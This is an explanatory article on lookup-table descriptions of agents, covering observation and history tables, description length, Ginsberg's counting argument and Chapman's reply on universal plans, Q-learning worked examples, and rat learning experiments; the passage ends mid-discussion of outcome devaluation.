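# Lookup-table models of agents and compressed representations of their policies

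## Agents as mappings from observations to actions

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on those surroundings. People, dogs, thermostats and chess programs are all agents. A complete description of an agent's behaviour would be a lookup table listing every situation the agent could meet and what it would do in each. For almost any agent worth studying, this table is far too large to build, but theorists keep it as an idealisation because it separates what an agent does from the machinery that produces the behaviour. A small program can often produce the same behaviour as an enormous table. A good part of agent theory deals with how that is possible and what an observer can infer about the program from the behaviour alone.

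An agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation (older texts say stimulus or percept), such as a camera frame, a keystroke or a price. It then takes an action, which affects the environment, and the environment produces the next observation. The sequence of observations and actions so far is the agent's history. *Agents and Environments* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) gives the example of a household program that buys toilet paper. Every day the program observes the price and the number of rolls in stock, and its action is the number of rolls to order. The order can depend on any price the program has observed so far, but not on future prices.

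A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions if the agent randomises. Here "situation" can mean a single observation, a state of the world or a whole history, depending on what the rows of the table stand for. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use one row for each possible sequence of observations and call the resulting mapping the agent function.

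Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. The cleaner observes which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. Two locations and two conditions make four possible observations, so a policy that responds only to the current observation fits in four rows:

| Observation | Action |
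|---|---|
| A, clean | Right |
| A, dirty | Suck |
| B, clean | Left |
| B, dirty | Suck |

Changing the entries in the right-hand column gives a different agent. With four possible actions for each of the four rows, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways to fill in the column, most of them useless. How good a table is depends on the environment and the scoring rule. Russell and Norvig award one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps. They assume that clean squares stay clean, that sucking always works, and that the designer does not know in advance where the dirt is or where the cleaner will start. Under these rules, no agent has a higher expected score than the one defined by the four rows above.

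### The table-driven agent

The most literal way to turn a table into a working agent is what Russell and Norvig call the table-driven agent. It stores the complete table, which the designer has filled in beforehand, and a list of observations, which starts empty. It carries out the same three steps each time it receives a new observation.

1. Append the observation to the end of the list.
2. Look up the whole list in the table.
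3. Return the action in that row.

Suppose the cleaner starts on A, which is clean, while B is dirty. The list is [A, clean] and its row contains Right, so the cleaner moves to B. The next observation extends the list to [A, clean], [B, dirty], whose row contains Suck. The agent never predicts or compares anything. Any intelligence it displays comes from how the table was filled in, and learning would mean changing the table's entries.

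### Observation tables and history tables

The four-row table is an observation table, with one row for each current observation. The table-driven agent uses a history table, with one row for each history. The vacuum cleaner's history table needs 4 rows for the first step and 16 more for the second. One can rewrite any observation table as a history table by giving each history the action listed for its last observation. The reverse is often impossible, because the action in a history table can also depend on earlier observations.

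Suppose the scoring stays the same except that the cleaner loses one point for every move, a variant that Russell and Norvig set as an exercise. The sensible behaviour is now to check both squares, clean whatever is dirty and then stop. No observation table can produce this behaviour, because such a table has only one entry for each observation. If the entries for a clean A and a clean B both send the cleaner to the other square, it moves back and forth between two clean squares for ever. If either entry gives any other action, a cleaner that starts on that clean square never reaches dirt on the other one.

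A history table has room for the distinction. These are the rows for a cleaner that starts on A, up to the point where it stops. After that every row contains "Do nothing", and the rows for a start on B mirror these:

| Observations so far | Action |
|---|---|
| [A, clean] | Right |
| [A, clean], [B, clean] | Do nothing |
| [A, clean], [B, dirty] | Suck |
| [A, clean], [B, dirty], [B, clean] | Do nothing |
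| [A, dirty] | Suck |
| [A, dirty], [A, clean] | Right |
| [A, dirty], [A, clean], [B, clean] | Do nothing |
| [A, dirty], [A, clean], [B, dirty] | Suck |
| [A, dirty], [A, clean], [B, dirty], [B, clean] | Do nothing |

The second row and the mirror-image row for [B, clean] alone, where the action is Left, have the same current observation but different actions because of what came before. Using the history makes a large difference in points. If both squares are clean at the start, the shuttling cleaner collects 2,000 points and loses 1,000 of them to its moves, while the cleaner using the history table moves once and ends with 1,999. A cleaner that always stays put on a clean square does slightly better in that case, with 2,000. But if B is dirty, it ends with 1,000, while the cleaner using the history table ends with 1,998 (counting clean squares after each action).

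Memory can also make up for a missing sensor. Russell and Norvig remove the cleaner's location sensor, which leaves only two observations, dirty and clean. An observation table then has a single entry for "clean". If that entry is Left, a cleaner that starts on A stays there forever, and the same happens on B if the entry is Right. A cleaner that chooses between Left and Right by flipping a coin reaches the other square in two steps on average. A history table can get it there from either start without randomness, by trying Left and then Right.

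The coin-flipping cleaner is also a reason to include actions in the history. In a deterministic table, the observations already determine every past action, so listing the actions adds no information. But after a coin flip, the last move is the only evidence of where the cleaner is.

### One table, many programs

The table describes an agent from the outside. In principle, an experimenter could compile it by trying every possible sequence of observations and recording the responses. If the agent randomises, the experimenter would repeat each sequence to estimate the probabilities. For this reason, Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, which the table records, from the agent program, the finite procedure that runs on a physical machine and produces the actions.

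Different programs can implement the same agent function. A three-line program (if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if on A, move right; otherwise, move left) behaves exactly like a table-driven agent with the corresponding history table. The history table for the cleaner that checks both squares and stops grows with every step, yet a program can produce the same behaviour with one bit of memory, which records whether the cleaner has moved yet. One bit is enough because the cleaner never leaves a square dirty, so once it has moved, the square behind it must be clean.

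Poole and Mackworth make the same distinction in different terms. A transduction is the function from histories to commands, and a controller is an implementation of it. They also point out that an agent has no direct access to its history, only to its current observation and whatever it has stored. Their toilet-paper buyer orders four dozen rolls when there are fewer than five dozen in stock and the price is below 90 per cent of its average over the last 20 days. One controller for this stores the last 20 prices. A simpler one stores a single running estimate of the average. This estimate gives more weight to recent prices, so the simpler controller will sometimes order when the other would not, and strictly speaking its policy is slightly different.

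An agent's mapping from observations to actions depends on both its program and the machine that runs it. If the environment changes while the agent is deliberating, the agent is in effect doing nothing during that time, so running the same program on a faster processor can produce a different table. Some tables cannot be produced by any program, because there are uncountably many ways to fill in an infinite table of observation histories but only countably many finite programs.

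Almost anything fits this description of an agent, so we learn little about a system from the fact that it fits. Russell and Norvig give the example of a pocket calculator, which observes "2 + 2 =" and acts by displaying "4". This description is correct but hardly helps anyone understand the calculator.

### World models, utility and action values

Many agent programs contain more than a set of responses, such as a world model or utilities. A world model predicts what follows from an action in a situation. It covers how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will be closer in a moment) and what the agent's actions do (turning the steering wheel clockwise turns the car to the right). Utility is a number that expresses how desirable an outcome is. Since an action can usually lead to several outcomes, an agent that uses utilities compares actions by expected utility, which is the average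 utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose the vacuum cleaner is on a clean square A with ten steps left, loses one point per move as before, and has a 0.3 probability of finding B dirty. Utility is the number of points gained or lost compared with staying put. If B is dirty, the cleaner loses one point by moving there, sucks up the dirt on the second step and earns the extra point for a clean B nine times, for a net gain of 8. If B is clean, the cleaner loses one point by moving. The expected utility of moving is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−1) = 1.7, compared with 0 for staying, so an agent that maximises expected utility moves. If the probability of dirt were only 0.1, the expected utility of moving would be −0.1 and the agent would stay.

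The figure of 1.7 assumes that the cleaner stops once both squares are clean. If it went back to shuttling, later moves would cancel the gain, and the same first step would be worth −7 on the same scale. Because an action's worth depends on what the agent does next, action value is defined relative to a policy. It is the expected total reward from taking an action in a situation and then following that policy, where reward means the points received at each step.

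An agent can do well without containing any of this. The three-line program has no utility function and no probabilities, yet it is rational under the original scoring, which does not penalize moves.

### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a fixed language, that reproduces it. Most authors call this Kolmogorov complexity. A million-row table with the same action in every row has a very short description, but most tables that long do not, because there are far fewer short programs than tables of that length.

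The definition depends on a choice of language, but only up to a point. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, proved a theorem with the following consequence. Take any two languages that are general enough to express every computation, and write K₁(x) and K₂(x) for the description lengths of an object x in each. Then there is a constant c such that

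|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is because one can write an interpreter for the second language in the first. Putting that interpreter in front of any program in the second language gives a program in the first, so K₁(x) exceeds K₂(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument holds with the languages swapped. The constant depends on the two languages but not on x.

An interpreter of a few thousand bits adds little to the description of a table of many millions of bits, but it can outweigh everything else in the description of a small object. The four-row vacuum table is one of 256 possibilities, so 8 bits are enough to identify it, but a program that prints it in any ordinary programming language is many times longer. In the extreme case, according to *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on measuring the complexity of short sequences, every sequence has minimal complexity on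 some machine. So for any small policy, it is possible to choose a language that makes it simple. According to *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013), this dependence on the choice of machine is especially troublesome for strings shorter than the universal machine itself, which is typically hundreds to thousands of bits long.

Kolmogorov recognized from the start that measured complexity depends on the description language. He thought it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about 1100. But he expected complexities measured in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would leave the complexity of *War and Peace* more or less uniquely defined.

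No algorithm can compute description length in general, even for large objects. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that the best one can do is search over all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one found so far that generates the object, which gives an upper bound that can only improve. Description length also ignores running time. Kolmogorov named this as a disadvantage of his own proposal, since some objects have very short programs that would take absurdly long to finish. Such a program is of little use to an agent that has to act before the next observation arrives.

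## How large a complete behaviour table is

The number of rows in a history table depends on P, the number of different observations possible at each step, and T, the number of steps the agent runs for. There are P histories of length one. Each can continue in P ways, which makes P^2 histories of length two, P^3 of length three and so on. A table for the agent's whole lifetime therefore has

P + P^2 + P^3 + … + P^T rows.

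The vacuum cleaner has P = 4, so its table has 4 rows for one step, 20 for two steps, 84 for three and 1,398,100 for ten. Russell and Norvig score it over 1,000 steps, which would take about 10^602 rows. If the rows also list past actions, each extra step also multiplies the count by the number of actions.

With A possible actions and R rows, there are A^R ways to fill in the action column. That gives 256 versions of the cleaner's four-row observation table and about a trillion versions of its two-step history table. For a ten-step history table, the number of versions has more than 840,000 digits.

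Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* estimates that a lookup table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The table is this large partly because it is indexed by history. Many games pass through the same position, so a table with one row per position would be much smaller, though still far too large to store. When observations are detailed, even a table indexed only by the current observation can be impossibly large. There are 2^400, or about 10^120, possible black-and-white images of 20 × 20 pixels.

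Many of these rows describe histories that cannot happen. In the cleaner's world a clean square stays clean, so no cleaner observes [A, clean] followed by [A, dirty]. For the cleaner that checks both squares and stops, the nine rows given earlier cover every history that can occur from its start on A until it stops.

Compressible tables are rare. Suppose writing out the action column takes N bits. There are then 2^N possible tables, but fewer than 2^(N−10) programs shorter than N−10 bits. Each program produces at most one table, so fewer than one table in 1,000 can be compressed by more than ten bits. For the ten-step cleaner, N is about 2.8 million. The argument only counts bit strings, so it holds for any programming language.

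A more efficient code for the entries makes the table smaller if some actions are much more common than others. But *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even with the most efficient code, the table grows with the number of entries. A program that computes the entries need not grow at all, if such a program exists for the policy.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed working out an agent's response to every situation in advance, so that it would not have to stop and replan when something unexpected happened. He called the result a universal plan. His example was an agent stacking blocks while a baby wanders around and occasionally knocks them over. Two years later, *AI Magazine* published a debate about the idea, which opened with an attack by Matthew Ginsberg.

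Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* defines a universal plan as an arbitrary function from situations to primitive actions, which the agent can carry out immediately. Such a plan is a policy in which no entry tells the agent to deliberate further. Ginsberg assumed for the sake of argument that someone had already worked out the action for every situation, and asked how much hardware an agent would need to store them all. His argument has four steps.

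1. An agent with n on/off sensors can face 2^n situations. This assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action.
2. If the agent has a actuators, each of which it can switch on or off, it has 2^a possible responses to each situation. That makes (2^a)^(2^n) policies.
3. Suppose the agent stores its policy as a circuit of g gates, each with two inputs and one output. There are 16 types of gate. Someone describing the circuit must give the type of each gate and say where each of the 2g gate inputs and a actuator signals comes from, with g + n sources to choose from. So there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits.
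4. A circuit implements at most one policy. If there are far more policies than circuits of a given size, almost all policies need a larger circuit.

An agent with 20 binary sensors and one binary actuator has 2^1,048,576 possible policies. There are at most 2^23,999 circuits with 1,000 gates, so circuits of that size can implement almost none of these policies. The bound on the number of circuits reaches the number of policies at about 31,000 gates. Each extra sensor squares the number of policies.

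Ginsberg concluded that a universal plan would need on the order of 2^n gates, but with one actuator his own equation gives only roughly 2^n/(2n) for large n. The standard result is twice that. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions from n bits to one bit need at least about 2^n/n gates, and Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that about 2^n/n gates are always enough. *Separating Circuits* (2021) gives both bounds. The factor of two arises because Ginsberg's formula counts each circuit once for every way of numbering its gates, which overstates the number of small circuits.

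| Sensors (n) | Situations (2^n) | Policies with one actuator | Gates for a typical policy (about 2^n/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | about 10^316,000 | 52,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | about 10^323,000,000 | 36 million |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | about 10^(3.4 × 10^14) | 2.3 × 10^13 |

So Ginsberg's estimate was too high by a factor of n, the number of sensors. His objection to universal plans still holds, because each additional sensor nearly doubles the size of the circuit.

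For a typical policy, the circuit is no more compact than the table. Each gate takes roughly n bits to specify, so 2^n/n gates take about 2^n bits, the same as the action column. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) recasts Shannon's theorem this way. If most functions had small circuits, descriptions of those circuits would compress most tables, but there are too few short descriptions for that.

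An agent might get by with an approximation. Ginsberg considered a circuit that chooses a slightly different action, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, but replied that the problem remains even if the circuit only has to decide whether to act at all. A calculation in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) applies to circuits that get some situations wrong. A coin flip matches a typical one-actuator policy in half of all situations. A circuit that matches it in 60 per cent can be on the order of 25 times smaller than an exact one, but its size still grows exponentially with n.

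### Chapman's reply

David Chapman and Phil Agre had built a program called Pengi, which Ginsberg classed as an approximate universal plan. Ginsberg thought the approach suited tasks such as playing a video game but was too inflexible for tasks that call for thought. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument applies to functions in general, not specifically to those that map sensors to actions. It shows that an arbitrary function needs a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of inputs. By the same reasoning, he argued, vision would be impossible because it would take computation exponential in the number of pixels, and business data processing would take work exponential in the number of records.

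These tasks are feasible because they are structured rather than arbitrary functions. The rules of a domain exclude many theoretically possible inputs, and a program can sort the rest into categories with little computation. Chapman expected the same of the relationship between perception and action. He also pointed out that Ginsberg had relied on this kind of structure himself. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so Ginsberg had to explain why his argument did not rule out planning. He answered that planning works because the environment behaves predictably.

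Chapman's objection is logically correct. A count of all policies cannot show that the policy for a particular task is among the large ones, and this is very hard to show by any other method. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), the best lower bound for an explicitly defined function was about 3.1n gates, of the same two-input kind that Ginsberg uses, until a 2026 preprint raised it to about 3.5n. An OpenAI model may since have found a bound that grows faster than n. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers noticed it inside a long OpenAI preprint of November 2026 on matrix multiplication. Specialists have yet to confirm the proof. If it holds up, checking whether a list contains a duplicate takes at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a, a bound still far smaller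 than 2^n/n.

Chapman offered a separate demonstration that useful policies are small, which his objection alone does not show. He used a problem that Ginsberg had chosen as a hard case, in which nine lettered blocks must be stacked to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 situations, and Ginsberg thought it impractical to specify an action for each unless the sensors were unusually helpful. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had already found a universal plan for this problem, but it used sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to clear a given block.

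Chapman's block-stacking program solves the more general problem of copying any stack it sees. Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, for which he counted 45!, or about 10^56, configurations, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. The program has a central circuit of 152 gates and a visual system that maintains a handful of markers, which are pointers to places in the image. The central circuit can access only what is marked. It can make the visual system find a block with a given label or move a marker.

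1. Place a marker on any block, walk it down to the table and then jump it to the right until there is nothing further along. It is now at the bottom of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy.
2. Read the label there, find a block with the same label and put a second marker on it.
3. Walk a third marker up to the top of the stack that contains this block. If there is anything on top of the block, move the topmost item to the table and repeat this step.
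4. Put the block on top of the growing copy, whose top has its own marker.
5. Move the first marker up by one block. If it is over empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The program never represents the whole arrangement of blocks. When it digs out a block, it moves all the blocks on top to the table, regardless of which ones they are. Chapman blamed the apparent difficulty of the problem on the usual representation, a database recording which block is on which. Such a database distinguishes a vast number of situations that call for the same action.

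### Structure, state and perception

The reduction from 10^56 configurations to 152 gates combines savings from the program's state, its perception and the structure of the task. The task's structure seems to account for most of it.

The best evidence comes from a later paper on the same kind of problem, *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), in which Schoppers objected to Ginsberg's assumption that sensors are independent. Suppose there is one sensor for each statement of the form "block x is on block y". With 45 blocks there are 1,980 such sensors and about 10^596 combinations of readings, nearly all of them physically impossible. Schoppers therefore estimated plan size from the number of situations that can occur, w, and found that a plan should grow on average in proportion to w/log w. Even with impossible situations excluded, Chapman's 10^56 configurations would require around 10^54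 gates, ignoring a constant factor, which is still far too many to build.

But actual universal plans for stacking N blocks grow only in proportion to N^3, which is 91,125 for 45 blocks, again ignoring a constant factor. Schoppers attributed the difference to variables. A rule such as "to clear a block, first clear whatever is on top of it" applies to every block, so the plan doesn't need a separate entry for each arrangement. These plans have no memory and depend only on the current situation. In this task, structure alone reduces the size from about 10^54 to roughly 10^5.

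Such rules can exploit a lot of repetition. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, describe a policy of this kind as a set of plans, one for each state from which the agent can reach the goal. Plans from different starting points often share long segments. Modularity can also make a representation smaller. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* illustrates this with Shannon's estimate that an arbitrary function of 20 inputs needs about 52,000 gates. A function that splits into two functions of ten inputs each needs about 100 gates for each, plus whatever combines their outputs, but most functions do not split this way.

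State lets Chapman's program reuse the same gates. Its markers record which block it is copying and where the new stack is, so a small circuit can carry out one simple operation at a time. A circuit without memory would have to work all this out again from each image. Chapman cited John Tsotsos's result that, in vision, a small amount of state reduces the circuit's size from exponential to proportional to the number of pixels. However, state does not overcome the counting argument in general. An agent with memory can implement a history table, but there are even more history tables than observation tables, and a typical history table is just as incompressible.

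The figure of 152 gates understates the size of the whole system because it leaves out the visual system. Finding a block with a given label requires searching the whole scene, but the central circuit can call on this search as a single operation. Chapman argued that a parallel machine could perform the visual operations efficiently, but in his program the visual system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulator's data.

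Ginsberg had anticipated this kind of problem. In the extreme case, a sensor could report "You should take action 1 now", and the circuit behind it would be trivial. Chapman's visual operations are much less suspect, since nearly all of them would be equally useful for other tasks. A full count would have to include them, but a circuit that searches for a labelled block grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. For 45 blocks, the total would be well above 152 gates but far below 10^54.

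### When a small policy exists

The block-stacking program shows that one task has a small policy, but other tasks may not have one. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström concluded that neither side had settled the matter rigorously. They considered universal plans that are small (their size is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem description), fast (their running time has the same kind of bound) and always reach the goal when it is reachable. They proved that some planning problems have no such plan unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists widely believe it does not.

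Their proof encodes logical formulas as planning problems. For each number of variables n, it constructs one set of actions and one goal, and the starting state encodes the formula. The agent can reach the goal exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula, and it never needs more than 8n^3 + 2n steps. Running a small, fast universal plan until it succeeded or gave up would therefore quickly determine whether any formula with n variables is satisfiable. By a theorem of Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Unlike Ginsberg's count, this result concerns policies for a specific goal. It also covers any method of compression, including Schoppers's variables.

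The limit may depend on how good the behaviour has to be. Chapman's program and Schoppers's plans get blocks into place, but Jonsson and Bäckström cite Bart Selman's proof that, under a similar assumption, for some block-stacking goals no small, fast universal plan always finds the shortest sequence of moves.

Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, found a related trade-off between the number of layers and the number of moves in neural networks that apply the same parameters to every object. They trained two networks to clear a particular block, one with three layers and one with more layers for larger problems. Both always succeeded, but with 50 blocks the three-layer network took 15.7 moves on average and the deeper one took 3.5. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, their analysis does not yield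 a compact network, and they consider it unlikely that any network of fixed size can solve it in general.

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) proved in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* that universal plans that make random choices can be both small and fast for a restricted class of problems. Finding plans for that class is still as hard in the worst case as planning in general.

### Storing only some of the answers

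Jonsson and Bäckström showed that a plan always exists if it only has to be small or only has to be fast. A complete table arranged as a decision tree takes exponential space, but the agent can quickly find the entry it needs. A planner that recomputes the shortest plan at every step and returns only the first action takes little space, but may take exponential time.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as a cache, a store of ready-made reactions to classes of situations. The cache takes up space but reduces the average time the agent needs to choose a response. Schoppers thought Ginsberg was arguing from one extreme, where the agent saves space but takes longer to respond. He found both extremes undesirable but thought using more space was worthwhile.

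Nilsson suggested combining the two approaches by making "plan" one of the stored actions. The agent would react immediately wherever it had a stored answer and call a planner everywhere else. Ginsberg agreed that this avoids the size problem, but thought it changed the question, because the table would now be a way to compress plans the agent already had. Nilsson would need to show that his representation was compact, and that agents would have so many stored plans that compressing them mattered. Ginsberg doubted the second point because he expected most of the computation to go into deciding what to do when there was no stored plan. He was unimpressed by Schoppers's finding that a decision tree cut the time to look up a stored plan by about 30 per cent.

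*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) begins with a distinction that Ginsberg thought all three of them accepted. Pure reactive plans specify an action for every situation, whereas caching reactive plans do so only for some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. His counting argument applies to pure reactive plans. He had never objected to preparing for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the vaguely likely ones. A caching plan can be as small as its designer likes, because the agent can compute an action when it meets a situation the plan leaves out.

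## How learning changes the table

All the tables so far were complete before the agent took its first action. An agent that learns comes to respond differently to the same observation, and a table can represent this in two ways. One is an observation table whose entries change with experience. The other is a fixed history table, in which rows for longer histories list different actions from rows for shorter ones, even when the current observation is the same.

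To see that these descriptions are equivalent, suppose an agent plays three rounds on a slot machine with two levers, Left and Right. Each pull pays one coin or nothing. The agent pulls Left first. After that, it pulls the same lever if that lever just paid and switches if it didn't.

The machine looks the same at the start of every round, so the observation table has a single row, "machine ready". Its entry starts as Left, and the agent overwrites it with the other lever whenever a pull pays nothing. The history table for the same agent has seven rows:

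| History so far | Action |
|---|---|
| (none) | Left |
| Left paid | Left |
| Left paid nothing | Right |
| Left paid, Left paid | Left |
| Left paid, Left paid nothing | Right |
| Left paid nothing, Right paid | Right |
| Left paid nothing, Right paid nothing | Left |

To get the history table from the changing entry, follow the rewriting rule through every possible sequence of payouts and write down the entry it leads to. The reverse conversion works for any history table. Write H(h, o) for the action the table lists when an agent with history h observes o. After each history h, fill in the observation table with

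π_h(o) = H(h, o) for every possible observation o.

An agent that acts on π_h and rewrites it after every step behaves exactly like one that looks up its whole history in H, so no experiment on behaviour could distinguish the two descriptions. An experiment can only test a specific rule for rewriting entries, since each rule can produce only some history tables.

### Can a table-driven agent learn?

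A table-driven agent's behaviour can improve with experience even though its designer filled in every entry beforehand. A standard objection, that such an agent cannot learn, is therefore false as a claim about behaviour. Suppose one lever pays a coin with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the better lever is equally likely to be on either side. An agent that always pulls the same lever wins 1.5 coins on average over three rounds. An agent that follows the seven-row table, whose entries never change, wins 1.86 because it pulls the better lever 80 per cent of the time in the second and third rounds.

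The objection does apply to an observation table with fixed entries, which would make the agent treat every round alike.

To fill in a history table, a designer has to decide in advance how the agent should respond to every possible course of experience. A designer who can write a learning rule, such as the one-line rule for the slot machine, does not need to write the table.

### Learning one entry at a time

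The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the first general theory of how animals learn from rewards, the law of effect, in work published between 1898 and 1911. It says that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a situation where the action had satisfying consequences, and less likely if the consequences were unpleasant. In a lookup-table model, each row contains a probability for every action, and rewards shift the probabilities in the row the animal has just used.

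In the 1950s, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller expressed this idea as a formula. In a simple version of their rule, an action with probability p that earns a reward gets the new probability

p + a(1 − p),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If the action earns nothing, its probability falls to p − bp, where b plays the same role for failures. With a = 0.2, an action that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.6 after one reward and 0.68 after two. Each reward closes a fifth of the remaining gap to certainty.

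This rule is of little help when the reward comes later. A vacuum cleaner that moves from a clean square to a dirty one gains nothing until it sucks up the dirt on the following step, so the rule would strengthen sucking but not moving. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, deals with the delay by storing action values instead of probabilities. For every situation s and action a, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the action value if it acts as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes action a in s, receives reward r and ends up in situation s′, it makes the update

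Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the row for the new situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on what just happened. The step size α determines how much of that gap the agent closes.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner starts with every value at 0, uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and receives one point for each square that is clean after its action.

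1. The cleaner is on B, which is dirty, while A is clean. It sucks, both squares are now clean, and it receives 2 points. All the values in the row for its new situation, [B, clean], are still 0. The value of sucking in [B, dirty] becomes 0 + 0.5 × (2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 1.
2. In a later run, the cleaner starts on A, which is clean, while B is dirty. It moves right and receives 1 point. The highest value in the row for [B, dirty] is now 1, so the value of moving right from [A, clean] becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.95.

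After these two updates, the table looks like this:

| Observation | Left | Right | Suck | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| A, dirty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, dirty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second update uses a number from the row for [B, dirty] but doesn't change it, because each update changes exactly one cell. The cleaner has learned that sucking up dirt on B earns a reward, but the value of sucking on a dirty A is still 0. It has to learn that value separately, which is one reason why learning a large table takes so many samples.

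The values change, but the agent still has a fixed history table, because the starting values and the history determine the current values and therefore the probability of each action.

### Learning that never settles

A learner's entries need never stop changing. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a fixed history table, a function from histories to probabilities of actions. They then choose a set of base agents and describe learning as switching between them. In the slot-machine example, the base agents could be "always Left" and "always Right". A continual learner never settles on one base agent for good, whatever its history.

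If both levers sometimes fail to pay, the slot-machine agent is a continual learner by this definition, because it could always switch again. If Right always pays, the agent stays with Right forever once Left fails to pay.

Whether an agent counts as switching between base agents depends on which base agents are chosen. If "repeat after a win, switch after a loss" is one of them, the agent that follows this rule never switches between base agents. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many sets of base agents that exclude the agent itself but still let it be described as switching among them. They accept that the choice of set is mathematically arbitrary but argue that the agent's design usually settles it in practice. For a neural network, each setting of the weights is a base agent, and the training procedure determines how the network moves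 from one to another.

"A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning" says that a problem calls for continual learning if all the best available agents are continual learners. Its example is a grid world with ten versions that differ in their walls and rewards. At every step the world has a 0.1 per cent chance of changing to another version, and the agent can't observe which version it is in. The paper compares two Q-learning agents, one with a constant step size of 0.1 and one with a step size that shrinks to zero. Both took a random action 15 per cent of the time. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average, which the paper calls unsurprising. Once the other agent's step size is close to zero, its value estimates barely change, and they are wrong as soon as the world changes.

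A frozen observation table is a handicap in this example, but in a game like Go an agent could in principle learn to play perfectly and then stop learning. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has concentrated too much on agents that find a solution and stop learning.

### Latent learning

In both the law of effect and Q-learning, the table's entries change in response to reward. This is at best an incomplete account of how animals learn.

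According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century often compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensory signals to outgoing responses. On this view, learning strengthens the connections. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought this account was far too simple. In 1930, he and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which hungry rats ran through a maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11 onwards.

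Each rat had one run a day. According to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout without any reward but had not used this knowledge until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

The Q-learning rule above would not produce this result. If all values start at zero and there is no food, every update adds α × (0 + γ × 0 − 0) = 0, so ten days in the maze would not change the table. The first meal changes only the value of the last correct turn. The next run passes some of that value back to the turn before it. Even if the rat made no mistakes, the values at the first junction would not change until the 14th rewarded run.

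A rule that credits the whole route after a single meal would be faster, but it would also strengthen any wrong turns the rat made along the way. A better explanation is that the rats had learned what follows from each turn, which is a world model in the sense used earlier. If they had instead been learning from reward all along, because leaving the maze was itself rewarding, the third group should have performed well before day 11.

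### Outcome devaluation

Latent learning shows that animals can learn without reward. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson asked whether a rat that has learned to press a lever for food still takes the food into account when it presses. If reward has only strengthened the connection between the lever and pressing, the rat should keep pressing even when it no longer wants the food.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type for free. The rats received the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in another. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the other an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation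 on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the rats earned sucrose pellets, and injections of lithium chloride made them ill after they ate the pellets.

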